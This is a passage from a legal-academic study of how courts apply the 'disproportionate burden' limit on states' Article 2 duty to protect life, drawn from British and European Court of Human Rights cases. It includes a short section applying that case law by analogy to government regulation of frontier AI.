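British judges have absorbed the burden limit into a general standard of reasonableness. Lord Carswell set out that standard in a case about the death of Robert Hamill, a Catholic man fatally injured in an affray in Portadown, Northern Ireland, in 1997. Police officers allegedly sat in a nearby Land Rover without intervening. The inquiry into the death wanted to question serving and retired officers, some of whom asked for anonymity because they feared attacks by dissident groups. The inquiry refused all but one of them. The officers won in the Northern Irish courts, but the House of Lords decided for the inquiry.

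New Law Journal's *In re Officer L* (2007) reports Lord Carswell's view that the threshold of a real and immediate risk is high and does not vary with the kind of decision the authorities are making. Proportionality comes in later, when the courts decide how strict to be about precautions. The authorities must do what is reasonable given the circumstances, "the ease or difficulty of taking precautions and the resources available". On this reading, a shortage of resources can reduce what the authorities must do about a danger, but it cannot make the danger less real.

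The inquiry won because it had asked the right question, which was whether the officers would be in materially greater danger if they gave evidence under their own names. Money did not decide the case, since withholding a name from the public costs very little. In the Osman formula a disproportionate burden limits the duty, but under Lord Carswell's standard in *Officer L* the available resources are one consideration alongside the ease of the precaution. A general shortage should therefore not excuse an authority that omitted a cheap precaution.

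A year later, resources played a different role in the House of Lords' *Chief Constable of the Hertfordshire Police v Van Colle* (2008). One judge called the Osman test stringent and found this "hardly surprising", given the Strasbourg Court's reasons for the burden limit. Scarcity is one of those reasons, so it helps to explain why the whole test is hard to satisfy, which comes close to counting the same shortage more than once.

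In *Rabone and another v Pennine Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2012), the UK Supreme Court ruled against an NHS trust under the reasonableness standard. Melanie Rabone, who was 24, tried to kill herself in March 2005, recovered enough to leave hospital and then cut her wrists at the end of the month. Her psychiatrist advised that she return to hospital, but there were no beds. On 11 April she tied a lamp flex around her neck, and the hospital admitted her as a voluntary patient. Eight days later the psychiatrist let her go home for two days, although her mother was worried, and Melanie hanged herself the next day.

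The judges held unanimously that the hospital owed her the operational duty even though it had not detained her, and that it had breached this duty because no reasonable psychiatrist would have allowed the leave. Her parents received £5,000 each. The shortage of beds did not help the hospital, because by then she had a bed and only needed to stay in it. If she had died on 7 April, while she was waiting for one, the case would have been much harder. The hospital could have argued that it was full, and her parents could have asked whether another hospital had room or whether a patient at lower risk could have gone home. Judges can answer such questions about the use of existing beds without deciding how many beds the country should have.

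*Smith and another v Ministry of Defence* (2013) raised both kinds of question. Roadside bombs killed British soldiers travelling in Snatch Land Rovers, a lightly armoured vehicle, while British forces served in Iraq between 2003 and 2009. Their families said that the ministry should have supplied better protected vehicles or kept the Snatch off certain patrols. The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the claims without a trial, and the UK Supreme Court refused by four votes to three.

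Lord Hope, who wrote the leading judgment, thought that dividing money between the armed services was a matter for politics. Modern equipment is very expensive, and ministers' judgment may influence a purchase as much as the generals' view of what they need. He therefore treated decisions about training, procurement and operations as outside Article 2 if they were made at a high level of command and closely linked to political judgment. He also excluded the acts and omissions of people in direct contact with the enemy, because plans rarely work as intended once fighting starts and troops may have to fight before their equipment arrives.

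That left a middle ground, where courts must avoid duties that are "unrealistic or disproportionate" but still give effect to Article 2 where it is reasonable to expect protection. "Unrealistic" is looser than "impossible", which favours the government. But Lord Hope saw no general reason why soldiers should be worse trained and equipped than police officers or firefighters before they go on active service. He also accepted that the operational duty could extend to procurement decisions taken on the ground.

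The families' complaint was about a budget if the army had too few safer vehicles because ministers had bought something else, but about a commander's decision if safer vehicles stood unused at the base while a patrol went out in a Snatch Land Rover. The UK Supreme Court could not tell which without evidence, so it left the matter for trial. Lord Hope warned the families that it was "far from clear" that they could prove a breach.

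Lord Mance, one of the three dissenters, objected to a different burden. He predicted that the majority's approach would make extensive litigation "almost inevitable" after military operations, and quite possibly during and before them. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 7th November 2013* (2013), a speaker who supported him had watched lawyers tell a fire officer that he was responsible for the deaths of colleagues who were close friends, and expected soldiers to face the same. This burden comes from having a duty that courts enforce, and would arise even if the missing precaution were cheap. It may be a reason to protect decisions made under fire, but it is a poor reason to protect a purchasing decision made in an office months earlier, when, as Lord Hope said of the training and equipment of tank crews, there was "time to think things through".

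Briggs (2021), in *When Are States (Not) Obliged to Save Citizens' Lives?*, argues that British courts have made the operational duty almost unenforceable, partly by abandoning the inquiry when they regard a decision as political or technical. He stresses that the authorities only have to try to protect a person, at greater or lesser expense, and infers that the duty imposes no great burden. This is true of a telephone call or a warning, but less convincing for armoured vehicles or round-the-clock guards, where a cheap attempt may not be a real one.

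*Smith* supports Briggs in part. The claims survived, but Lord Hope put high-level policy outside Article 2 when he could have kept it inside and reviewed it lightly. Even with a wide margin of appreciation, a government has to explain a choice that falls within the article, but it need not produce any figures for one that falls outside. Lord Hope's reasons were specific to war, because he relied on states' need to defend themselves and on the risks that soldiers accept when they enlist. People who live near a dangerous plant have accepted no such risks, and a court would need other reasons to treat a minister's failure to regulate the plant as beyond review.

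## How far does unpredictable human conduct excuse a state?

Another of the Court's reasons for the burden limit was that human conduct is unpredictable. More money can fix a shortage of police officers, but it cannot make people predictable. The police could try to lock up everyone who might be dangerous, but most of the people detained would never have hurt anybody.

Italy lets some prisoners work outside during the day and return to their cells at night, a regime called semi-liberty. According to government figures in the European Court of Human Rights' *Maiorano et autres c. Italie* (2009), 3,489 prisoners were on semi-liberty in 2004, and nine of them lost it for committing new offences. Abolishing the regime to prevent those offences would have kept nearly 390 other prisoners in their cells for each one who reoffended. The numbers were similar in the following years, so Italy could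 foresee that a few prisoners would commit crimes, but not which ones.

### Prisoners on leave

On 8 November 1989 three men robbed a bank in the Milan area, could not find their getaway car and tried to take one from a passing driver. When the driver, Mr Mastromatteo, accelerated, one of them shot him at point-blank range, and he died a few hours later. The gunman, M.R., was serving more than fifteen years for attempted murder, armed robbery and other offences. A judge had granted him his first prison leave, for two days, on 1 November, and he had not returned. Another of the robbers, G.M., was on semi-liberty. A.C., who was supposed to drive the getaway car, had also failed to return from leave.

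The victim's father complained to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber decided *Mastromatteo v. Italy* in 2002. The judges noted that nobody could have identified his son as a target, so the case concerned the state's duty to protect the general public from violent prisoners. They accepted that preparing such prisoners for life outside is a legitimate aim, and they thought the Italian system safe enough. Prisoners had to serve a minimum term and behave well, and a judge had to be satisfied that they were not dangerous. The government's figures for 1991 to 2001 also reassured the Court, since the share of prisoners who absconded from leave never exceeded 1.12 per cent.

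This part of the reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the figures describe years after the 1989 murder. The Court also counted as safeguards some strict rules on organised crime that Italy adopted only in 1992. A low failure rate after that reform does not show that the system was safe when the murder happened.

The judges unanimously found that the decisions to let these two men out did not breach the duty to prevent the killing. Prison staff had written good reports on both. Mr Mastromatteo's son would have lived if M.R. and G.M. had been in their cells, but the Court held that this was not enough to make Italy responsible. The authorities also needed to have had information pointing to a real and immediate threat to life. The father argued that they did, because the judge had granted M.R. leave a month after his former accomplice A.C. had absconded. The Court disagreed, since nothing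 suggested that M.R. and A.C. would plan a crime together.

Judge Bonello reluctantly agreed, because he could not find a strong enough causal link under the existing case law. He thought Italy should have to compensate the family whether or not anyone was at fault. He argued that society gains from preparing prisoners for release, so it should bear the loss when this goes wrong. He cited a French court that had held the state liable to a bank robbed by three convicts on temporary release. The other sixteen judges held that Article 2 does not require compensation without fault.

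### What the authorities had been told

Italy lost *Maiorano*, which concerned the same system. In 1976 a court sentenced Angelo Izzo to life imprisonment. He and two accomplices had abducted and abused two women and left them for dead in the boot of a car; one survived. In prison he took a guard hostage during an attempted escape and hid a knife. In 1993 he failed to return from leave, and the police found him in France with a pistol and false papers. But he had given prosecutors useful information since the 1980s, and prison staff and psychologists wrote favourably about how he had changed.

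In November 2004 a court in Palermo granted him semi-liberty. He was to work in Campobasso for an association that helped former prisoners and other people in difficulty. On 28 April 2005 he murdered Maria Carmela Linciano and Valentina Maiorano, the wife and daughter of a man he had met in prison.

The government called the murders entirely unpredictable. Izzo had been on good terms with both women, nobody in the family suspected him, and he could give no rational motive afterwards. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that nothing had suggested the two women would be targets when he obtained semi-liberty. It still unanimously found a breach, because the authorities should have seen that he might be dangerous to somebody.

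The Court said the Palermo judges should have been more cautious, given the prisoner's record of violence, escapes and broken rules. It also criticised them for not mentioning that a year earlier the police had found him in a hotel room with a young man who had a criminal record, in breach of his leave conditions. An Italian disciplinary body had already reprimanded two of the judges for such omissions.

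The second failure came after the Palermo decision. In December 2004 an informant in prison told a prosecutor that Izzo was planning a murder. The informant had heard that the target was a judge, not either of the women. The police tapped telephones and followed Izzo, and learned that he was breaking his conditions by meeting repeat offenders and visiting a bar. But nobody told the court in Campobasso, which could have sent him back to prison. The prosecutors pleaded that their investigation was secret. The Court replied that finding out whether Izzo was committing crimes could not take priority over protecting the public from him. Passing on the information would have taken almost no effort, so the burden limit could hardly have helped Italy.

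Both men had violent pasts, so that alone does not explain why the two cases came out differently. M.R. had been convicted of attempted murder, and a court had called him a danger to society. But Izzo's record was much longer, and much of it dated from his time in prison. The authorities also had fresh information that he was breaking the rules, and the Court gave this considerable weight.

*Bljakaj and Others v. Croatia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2014) also involved a recent warning. A mentally disturbed man with a history of domestic violence, alcohol abuse and illegal possession of guns threatened to kill his wife. She told the police, who did nothing. The next day he tried to kill her, then went to her lawyer's office, shot the lawyer dead and killed himself. The Court held that Croatia had failed to take reasonable measures to protect the lawyer, although the reported threat was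 against the man's wife. Here too, the authorities needed to foresee that the man was dangerous, but not whom he would kill.

It is less clear how recent the warning signs must be. In *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019), a voluntary patient in a psychiatric hospital killed himself. The Grand Chamber found no breach of the duty to protect his life, partly because he had shown no worrying signs in the days immediately before. One dissenting judge thought his suicide attempt twenty-six days before his death should have been enough warning.

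### Known patterns

Officials can better judge a warning about one person if they know how similar cases usually develop. The Council of Europe's page on *Branko Tomašić and others v. Croatia* describes a man whom the Croatian courts had jailed for making violent threats against his former partner and their infant daughter. The courts had also ordered psychiatric treatment, but he saw the prison doctor only five times during his sentence. Weeks after his release he shot the mother and child and then himself. The state knew who was dangerous, whom he had threatened and when he would be free, and the European Court of Human Rights found that it had not taken all reasonable steps.

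Research on domestic violence weakens the excuse further, and *Kurt v. Austria* requires officials to take that research into account. But a general pattern does not replace evidence about the individual. In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), the Court noted that domestic violence was widespread in Turkey, but it found that the authorities could have foreseen the attack because the victims had reported the husband's long history of assaults. If a pattern alone were enough, the police would have to guard every household with a violent member. Patterns can also help a government, as Italy's low rates of absconding did in *Mastromatteo*.

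### Decisions under time pressure

Dangerous people sometimes leave the authorities very little time to act. In October 2002, 41 Chechen rebels took more than 800 people hostage in the Dubrovka theatre in Moscow. On the third day, security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium through the ventilation system and stormed the building. The Moscow Times (2011) put the number of dead at 130, including ten children, some of whom died later in hospital.

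In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights applied a lenient standard to the authorities' decision to gas a theatre where rebels held hundreds of hostages, because they had made it under great time pressure, and found no breach. The court reviewed the rescue more strictly and found a breach, because Russia had planned and conducted it inadequately. The authorities had sent ambulance crews to the area and extra surgeons to several hospitals, but the hospitals had prepared for gunshot and explosion injuries, and the plan put nobody in overall charge of the rescue services at the theatre. The authorities could not predict what the rebels would do next, but they knew they were about to gas hundreds of hostages, who would need doctors.

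Time pressure does not excuse every failure before an attack either. In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights considered the 2004 seizure of a school in Beslan. The court let the authorities choose between guarding likely targets and pursuing the attackers, but it required the measures to be reasonably capable of preventing or reducing the known risk. It found that Russia's were not.

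### Does the excuse carry over to AI?

None of these cases was about technology, so they apply to frontier AI only by analogy. A government could be surprised by people who misuse a frontier model, by the companies that develop it, or by the model itself, and unpredictability is not an equally good excuse for all three.

Malicious users are most like the criminals in the case law. A government can foresee that somebody will ask a model for help with a poison, but it cannot know who, and monitoring everybody would intrude on the privacy of millions. If one user in a million tried, a model with a hundred million users would receive such requests from about a hundred people. As in *Mastromatteo*, a court could ask whether the safeguards as a whole were good enough. The comparison is partly unfavourable to governments, because Italian judges assessed each prisoner before letting him out, and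 nobody does this for each user of a chatbot. Restricting the model would avoid much of the problem of suspects' rights, since the police would not have to treat any particular person as a suspect. It would still inconvenience honest users, much as abolishing semi-liberty would have harmed prisoners who did not reoffend.

Developers are easier to predict. There are few of them, they plan ahead, and a state can require them to disclose their plans. A company that skips safety tests because a rival is about to release a model is responding to an obvious commercial incentive. Officials may not know which company will do this, or when, but they know competition creates the temptation, so they have reason to take a warning about a particular company seriously. If a regulator learned that a developer was breaking its safety conditions and did not tell the body that could suspend its licence, it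 would be in much the same position as the prosecutors in Campobasso.

The system's own behaviour is not human conduct, so the wording of *Osman* does not cover it. Some of the reasons behind that wording do not apply either. A model, unlike a suspect, has no right to liberty under the Convention, although restricting it may interfere with its owner's property. A developer can also run a model thousands of times before releasing it, whereas a judge cannot test beforehand how a prisoner will behave once released. Tests can still miss behaviour that appears only in real use. A government could reasonably plead that difficulty, but it would have to rely on the technical complexity of the field rather than the unpredictability of people.

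Arguably, unpredictability also raises the duty. If a government allows companies to go ahead with a system that nobody can reliably predict, it already knows of a reason to be careful. *Maiorano* gives this argument some support. In 1996 Izzo told a guard that he did not know how he would react if he met a certain prisoner, and the Court counted this among the worrying facts. The disciplinary body reasoned similarly that because semi-liberty is inherently risky, judges must follow the procedures scrupulously and read the whole file.

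The analogy between Izzo and an AI system has limits. Izzo's unpredictability was alarming because he had already killed, so an applicant would need evidence that the AI system could cause deaths, not only that it behaves erratically. Italy also decided to release Izzo from prison. A state without a licensing law has made no comparable decision about a particular model, although its parliament could have given it the power to make one.

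The opposing argument is that unpredictability only makes it harder to say what the state should have done. If experts do not know how a system will fail, they may be unable to say whether a particular test or a cap on computing power would have prevented the failure, and the applicant then cannot name a measure that satisfies the *Osman* test. It is also not enough to say that nobody would have died without the model, because *Mastromatteo* rejected the same reasoning about prisoners who could have been kept in their cells.

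Unpredictability is a good objection to a claim that the state should have required a specific technical safeguard. It is less convincing against measures that do not depend on knowing how the system will fail. A state can require developers to report dangerous behaviour and to delay a release until independent experts have tested the model, just as a judge can keep a prisoner in custody until the reports are ready. Reporting is a light burden, and a state that did not require it could hardly defend itself by calling the failure unpredictable. A halt to development would guard against even more kinds of failure, but would impose a far heavier burden.

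## Does the limit weigh less for man-made dangers?

The European Court of Human Rights has said that the burden limit deserves more weight when the threat comes from the weather than when it comes from a dangerous activity, meaning a man-made operation with inherent risk to life. A government can decide whether a rubbish tip may open, but it can't control the weather. Unpredictability is also a weaker excuse for failing to prevent deaths at a tip than for failing to prevent a killing by a prisoner on leave, because engineers usually know how a tip can kill people. Governments have still lost cases over both weather and dangerous activities, mostly after ignoring warnings.

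### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a rubbish tip on a hillside in Ümraniye, Istanbul. Four districts had dumped household waste there since the early 1970s under the authority of the city council. At first the nearest built-up area was about 3.5 kilometres away, but people gradually built homes closer to the tip without permission. Maşallah Öneryıldız, who lived with twelve relatives, built his in 1988. The authorities left the residents undisturbed, charged them council tax and supplied them with public services.

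Rotting waste gives off methane, which can explode when it makes up between 5 and 15 per cent of the air. In May 1991 court-appointed experts reported that the tip had no means of preventing such an explosion and that homes stood fifty metres from it. In early June the city council and two district councils asked a court to set the report aside, but never pursued the case. The prime minister's environment office, which received the report later that month, urged the city council and Ümraniye's district council to bring the tip into line with national regulations, but the city council did not do so. When the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court in August 1992 to close the tip temporarily, the city council opposed the request. It was planning modern replacement sites, due for completion in 1993.

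On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded and set off a landslide of refuse that buried about ten homes and killed thirty-nine people, nine of them relatives of Mr Öneryıldız. The district council had announced that it would allow no more dumping from 15 May.

Turkey argued that the danger had not been immediate and that Mr Öneryıldız had knowingly built an illegal house beside a tip. It also argued that the burden of acting would have been too great. In its view, the seven judges who first heard the case had blamed the authorities for not removing thousands of people from their homes, redeveloping a whole settlement and moving a tip overnight after more than twenty years of use. Turkey said that work on that scale required long planning and heavy investment, and that demolishing the slums would have been inhumane.

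The Grand Chamber accepted the principle behind this plea. It repeated the *Osman* formula and said that it should not replace the local authorities' view of the best policy with its own. It then considered a measure that the government had not described. Mr Öneryıldız's lawyer had argued that ventilation shafts would have prevented the disaster, and the judges thought that installing a gas-extraction system in time could have been effective "without diverting the State's resources to an excessive degree". Such a system generally draws gas out through perforated ducts or drains in the waste, and the tip can stay open while it runs.

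The Court did not estimate the system's cost, but it had other reasons to think Turkey could afford it. Turkey's own regulations of March 1991 required gas drainage, so the national authorities had already accepted the expense, and the Court described such systems as general practice. It also referred to Article 65 of the Turkish Constitution, which limits the state's social and economic tasks to what its finances allow, much like the German proviso of the possible. After the disaster, the local council covered the tip with earth and installed air ducts.

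Turkey had based its argument about the burden on the most expensive remedy, moving the settlement, but the Court considered an affordable one that could have worked, extracting the gas. The Court's approach is better, because the cost of moving residents is irrelevant if gas extraction would have kept them alive. But it meant the judges did not have to decide whether Turkey should have moved people if gas extraction had been impossible.

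The facts suggest that even this might not have been an excessive burden for the homes in most danger. Less than a month after the explosion, the city allocated Mr Öneryıldız a subsidised flat, which he agreed to buy for about €8,500. At that price, flats for the occupants of the thirteen huts that the police counted as destroyed would have cost about €110,000. The true cost would have been higher because the city subsidised the flats, and nobody could have known beforehand which huts the refuse would bury. But rehousing the people in most danger would still have been a much smaller task than rehousing thousands.

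A better argument for Turkey came from the mayor of Istanbul, who said at his criminal trial that the country had 2,000 rubbish tips and had not renovated any of them. One gas-extraction system may be cheap, but the total cost might be high if people living beside every tip could claim one. The requirement of a real and immediate risk would exclude tips with nobody living nearby. The Court did not examine the point.

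### The duty to license and supervise

The Court found that the authorities had breached the operational duty, because they knew of the danger and failed to remove it. It also found the regulatory framework defective. When an activity is dangerous, it said, the state must have rules on "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision", designed for the features of that activity and particularly for the level of risk to life. The judgment does not define the five stages separately, but the tip illustrates them:

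- **Licensing** means deciding whether the activity may go ahead, and where. Turkish regulations banned new tips within 1,000 metres of housing.
- **Setting up** means building the site safely, in this case with drains for the gas.
- **Operation** covers the daily running of the site, such as compacting the waste so that it does not slide.
- **Security** presumably includes fences and other barriers between the danger and the public. Nothing separated this tip from the homes below it.
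- **Supervision** means that somebody checks the operator and can make it correct its mistakes. Experts found that the environment ministry had not monitored the tip effectively.

The rules must also require practical precautions from everyone involved, include procedures for finding faults and errors, and respect the public's right to information. Turkey had not shown that it told the residents anything about the risk, and the Court added that telling them would not have been enough without more practical measures. Taking a cheap precaution is therefore not necessarily enough to satisfy the duty.

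Turkey already had safety regulations and mainly lacked enforcement. Enforcement is usually the expensive part, because a rule costs little to write but inspectors need salaries every year. Courts have little reason to accept that cost as an excuse when the state has a rule and hardly anyone checks whether operators follow it.

Enforcement may also have to include criminal penalties. Civil or disciplinary proceedings can be enough when officials cause a death by ordinary negligence. But when officials fully realise that a dangerous activity may kill people and still fail to take the necessary measures, a failure to prosecute them may breach Article 2, whatever other remedies the victims have. The Turkish courts gave the two mayors suspended fines worth about €9.70 for neglecting their duties and left open whether they were responsible for the deaths. The European Court found a second breach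 of Article 2 on this ground.

Turkey warned that under so broad a duty, a state could violate the right to life merely because someone lived near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory. The Court answered that the duty applies all the more to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. Whether the state did enough then depends partly on how serious the danger was and who caused it. So a resident near a power station can invoke Article 2, but will lose if the state has regulated the plant properly.

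### The mudslides at Tyrnauz

Mud flows down the rivers around Tyrnauz, a town of about 25,000 people in the Russian Caucasus, almost every year. In 1965 engineers finished a large channel to carry the mud past the town, and in early 1999 they added a dam upstream. A mudslide wrecked the dam that August. The Mountain Institute, a state agency that monitored such hazards, warned the regional government several times over the following year.

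In January 2000 the institute told the region's prime minister that rebuilding the dam did not appear financially or technically feasible. It proposed setting up posts to watch the river around the clock from mid-June to mid-September and warn the town, but nobody set them up. The institute would have provided the staff's pay and equipment, and had asked for 100,000 roubles towards supplies and transport. That was roughly €4,000 at the exchange rate implied by *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights valued 13,200 roubles in aid to the victims later that year at about €530.

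The first mudslide hit the town late on 18 July. Residents returned to their flats the next morning, and at 1 p.m. a stronger one destroyed the dam and brought down part of a nine-storey block. Vladimir Budayev died after staying behind to help his wife's parents escape. The official death toll was eight.

Russia called the disaster an act of God that no engineering could have stopped at short notice. Its own courts had found that the mud came at 2,000 cubic metres a second, four times what the dam could withstand. This is a stronger defence to the complaint about the dam than to the complaint about the observation posts, because people who are warned in time can leave a building however fast the mud comes.

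The Court repeated the burden limit and said that it deserves "even greater weight" in emergency relief after a weather event, which is beyond human control, than in dangerous man-made activities. It also said that the state's duties depend on the origin of the threat and on how far the state can reduce the risk.

Russia still lost, because the greater weight given to the burden limit does not help a government that cannot show any burden. Russia did not explain why it had refused the money. When the Court asked what other safety measures it had taken, it mentioned only the dam and the channel, which it had neglected. It found money for rebuilding in 2001, after the disaster. The Court concluded that the authorities "ended up by taking no measures at all" before the mud arrived.

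The distinction did make a difference to the claims for lost property. In *Öneryıldız* the Court held that the state should have taken the same measures to protect the house as to protect its occupants, because waste treatment is an activity that the state regulates and controls. In *Budayeva* it held that natural disasters "do not call for the same extent of State involvement", and the residents lost this part of the case. The judges were also unsure whether a repaired dam would have saved the flats, and a warning would not have saved them.

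The Court set a much higher standard for protecting lives, requiring the state to do "everything within the authorities' power" in disaster relief. It must have meant everything the authorities could reasonably be expected to do, because it had endorsed the limit on disproportionate burdens a few pages earlier, and a literal reading of the phrase would leave little room for that limit.

Tyrnauz also shows that natural and man-made dangers can be hard to separate. A geographer had written in August 1999 that the collapse of a dam can make a mudslide ten times more destructive, and the head of the Mountain Institute had refused to sign the acceptance report for the Tyrnauz dam. The second wave swept the dam's wreckage into the town, so a structure that the authorities had built and approved probably made the danger worse. It is more useful to ask how far the state could have reduced the risk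 than whether nature or people caused it.

### A reservoir, a shipyard and a building site

Both causes were also present in *Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2012. On 7 August 2001 the operators of the Pionerskoye reservoir in Vladivostok released so much water that it flooded homes downstream. One woman had to wade through breast-deep water carrying her 21-month-old child. More than two years earlier, the state-owned company that ran the reservoir had warned the city administration that rubbish, bushes and small trees were blocking the river channel.

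The UK Human Rights Blog's *Flooding claims from Vladivostok get to Strasbourg* (2012) explains that the Court did not fault the release itself, because so much water was flowing into the reservoir that the operators could not avoid it. The Court blamed the authorities for failing to keep the channel clear, warn residents and enforce planning rules that would have kept people from living in the path of the water. Nearly Legal's *it never rains but it pours* (2012) quotes the Court's further finding that the authorities had done nothing even after the flood, so the danger appeared to persist.

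Clearing a river channel is ordinary municipal work, and issuing a warning costs even less. Refusing permission to build on empty land also costs the authorities very little, but moving people out of existing houses can cost a great deal. A state that neglects planning for years therefore creates much of the expense that it may later plead as a burden, and it would be odd if this delay strengthened its defence.

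*Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014) concerned men who had breathed in asbestos while repairing ships at a state-run yard. One had died of a cancer associated with it. The Court found that Malta had neither passed adequate laws nor taken adequate practical steps to protect the workers and inform them of the danger. Warnings and proper masks are cheap compared with halting ship repairs. Removing the asbestos would have cost more, but a government that has not taken the basic precautions has a weak argument that better ones would have been too expensive.

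In *Cevrioğlu v. Turkey* (2016), a ten-year-old boy died after falling into a water-filled hole outside a private building under construction. The Court held the state responsible because it had not ensured effective inspection of the site. Inspecting sites costs more than covering or fencing off one hole, which a builder can do in an afternoon, because inspectors cannot know in advance which site has the hole. If a city has 2,000 building sites and inspects each four times a year, at half a day a visit, it needs 4,000 working days a year, or about eighteen full-time inspectors. A large city can afford that, and it can charge builders a fee to pay for it.

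### Toxic waste in Campania

The most expensive problem in this line of cases is the illegal dumping around Naples and Caserta, in an area Italians call the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires. For decades criminal groups, businesses and individuals dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste across ninety municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants. A parliamentary commission expressed concern about the dumping and rising cancer rates as early as 1996. FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025), a note by a group of English barristers, describes the European Court of Human Rights' judgment on the dumping as the first in which the Court found a breach of Article 2 over environmental pollution.

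*Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerned polluters acting outside the law, whereas most of the Court's earlier cases on dangerous activities, as it noted, involved lawful operations under existing regulations. The Court did not require proof that the pollution had caused any particular applicant's illness, though Italy pointed out that there was none. It found a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, and treated the risk as imminent because the applicants had lived for years in municipalities that the state had listed as affected. In line with a "precautionary approach", uncertainty about the precise effect on one person's health did not remove the duty to protect.

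This goes further than *Osman*, but not as far as the word "precautionary" may suggest. The authorities had long known of the general danger and knew that the waste released carcinogens such as dioxins. How much harm it had done to each resident remained uncertain. The Court did not say that a state must act when scientists disagree about whether a danger exists.

The Court required Italy to assess the pollution and manage the risks, investigate the effects on residents' health, combat the dumping, and give the public timely information. It allowed the authorities "a wide latitude" in how they did this, because the problem was exceptionally complex and they had to make choices about priorities and resources. It then examined whether Italy had acted with the speed, coordination and thoroughness that such a serious threat required.

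It had not. The authorities had known of the pollution since the 1990s but had no systematic way to identify the affected areas before a decree of December 2013. That decree covered only farmland and irrigation water, and eight years later they had still not assessed some of the plots. Parliament did not make trafficking and dumping waste specific serious offences until 2015. When the government was asked to show that it had prosecuted the polluters, it described seven sets of criminal proceedings, but only three satisfied the Court.

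The Court gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final to take general measures. Its notice, *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), lists a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. None of these is expensive in itself, but carrying out the strategy could be, because it would involve cleaning up contaminated land across the region. The judges did not estimate that cost or find that Italy had failed for lack of money. They mostly criticised delay and poor coordination.

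### Does a licence weaken the plea?

A government that has licensed a dangerous private business seems badly placed to rely on the burden limit. It cannot easily claim that protection was impossible, because it could have refused the licence or attached conditions. It can also make the operator pay for the precautions and, through fees, for the inspectors, which leaves the authorities with little expense. In *Öneryıldız* the Court gave a related reason for the operational duty when it stressed that the Turkish authorities had "set up the site and authorised its operation".

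That remark combines two things that do not always occur together. Public bodies ran the tip, the reservoir and the shipyard, so in those cases the state was both operator and regulator. The building site in *Cevrioğlu* is closer to a licensed private industry, and Turkey lost that case too, although inspecting a site is a modest burden.

Whether a state has licensed an activity should also matter little, and its power to control the activity is a better measure of its responsibility. If a licence by itself weakened a state's plea of disproportionate burden, a government could improve its defence by licensing nothing. The framework duty prevents this, because failing to regulate a known danger is also a breach. Italy had not authorised the dumping in Campania and still lost.

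These cases are much weaker evidence that a state must accept a very large burden when people cause the danger. The precautions that decided most of them were pipes, observation posts, a clear river channel, masks and inspections. The Court may have had few chances to consider costlier ones, because lawyers for bereaved families have good reason to name the cheapest precaution that would have worked, and judges who agree that the state should have taken it need not consider others. In Budayeva, the Court said only that the limit weighs more for natural disasters than for man-made dangers, not how much it weighs for either.

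Cannavacciuolo suggests how the Court treats protection that is expensive. It expected Italy to make a prompt, organised effort, but left the priorities largely to the state and did not require the land to be clean by a certain date. One judgment cannot establish a pattern, but it would make sense for the Court to look more at diligence and less at particular measures as the cost rises.

No government in the six cases lost because it had refused to close an industry. The Ümraniye tip case came closest, since the Court mentioned the city council's opposition to closing the tip among the authorities' failings. But the mayor had asked only for a temporary closure, and Istanbul already planned to replace the tip within months. The six cases therefore offer little direct support for a claim that a state must halt frontier AI development.

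## Do economic losses count as a burden on the authorities?

Closing a factory costs a government little. It has to issue an order, check that production has stopped, and may have to defend the order in court. The owners, workers, suppliers and customers bear nearly all of the loss. The judges in *Osman* wrote of a burden "on the authorities" and did not mention these people.

Suppose a chemical plant endangers its neighbours. Closing it would take €300,000 a year of officials' time, and the owners and workers would lose €50 million a year. On a narrow reading of the limit, only the state's own money, staff and effort count, so the burden is €300,000 a year, which few governments could call disproportionate to a serious danger. On a broad reading, every cost to society counts, so the burden is €50.3 million a year, and the government has a much better case for leaving the plant open.

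### The narrow reading

The wording of *Osman* supports the narrow reading, and so do the Court's reasons, which all concern police work. The judges also treated the suspect's rights as a separate consideration, which they probably would not have needed to do if the limit already covered harm to private people. This is only an inference, since the judges may not have had the question in mind.

The Court has also tended to count only public resources when it applies the limit, such as "the State's resources" in *Öneryıldız*. But a public body ran the tip in that case, so the judges had no private losses to consider. *Vilnes*, the case about the North Sea divers, is better evidence, because a duty to disclose the decompression tables might have deprived private companies of an advantage over their rivals. The Court did not count this loss in Norway's favour. It even said that the companies'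 "own commercial interest" in using rapid tables potentially added to the risk. When Stoyanova says that disclosure would not have been an unreasonable burden, she too means a burden on the state.

The narrow reading can be hard to apply because some private losses become public ones. When a plant closes, the state loses tax revenue and may have to pay unemployment benefits. If 11,000 people lost their jobs and each cost the treasury €15,000 a year, the total would be €165 million a year. A government could present that sum as a burden on the authorities even under the narrow reading.

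Public money also comes from private people. Munaretto reports that German constitutional scholars often make this point against costly rights, following the jurist Carl Schmitt's remark that the state can distribute only what it has taken from others. Fifty million euros spent on police guards and fifty million lost through a closure both leave citizens poorer. But one reason to treat them differently is that money spent on guards is no longer available for ambulances or flood defences, on which other people's lives depend, whereas most of a company's profits would never have gone to such things.

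### The broad reading

Stoyanova's view supports the broad reading. She sees the burden limit and reasonableness as expressing much the same concern, and she counts all the interests that a measure might affect. Her examples include *Mosley v. the United Kingdom* (2011), about whether newspapers should have to notify people before publishing stories about their private lives. The Court considered how such a duty might affect investigative journalism, an effect that would have fallen on newspapers and their readers, not the authorities.

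The history of the limit also offers some support. In *Öneryıldız*, the Court derived the limit from the margin of appreciation and referred to "difficult social and technical spheres", which echoes *Powell and Rayner v. the United Kingdom* (1990), a case about aircraft noise. Regulating aircraft noise has always involved the interests of airlines and travellers as well as the cost of running a regulator. If the limit comes from that line of cases, it would be odd for it to exclude economic losses.

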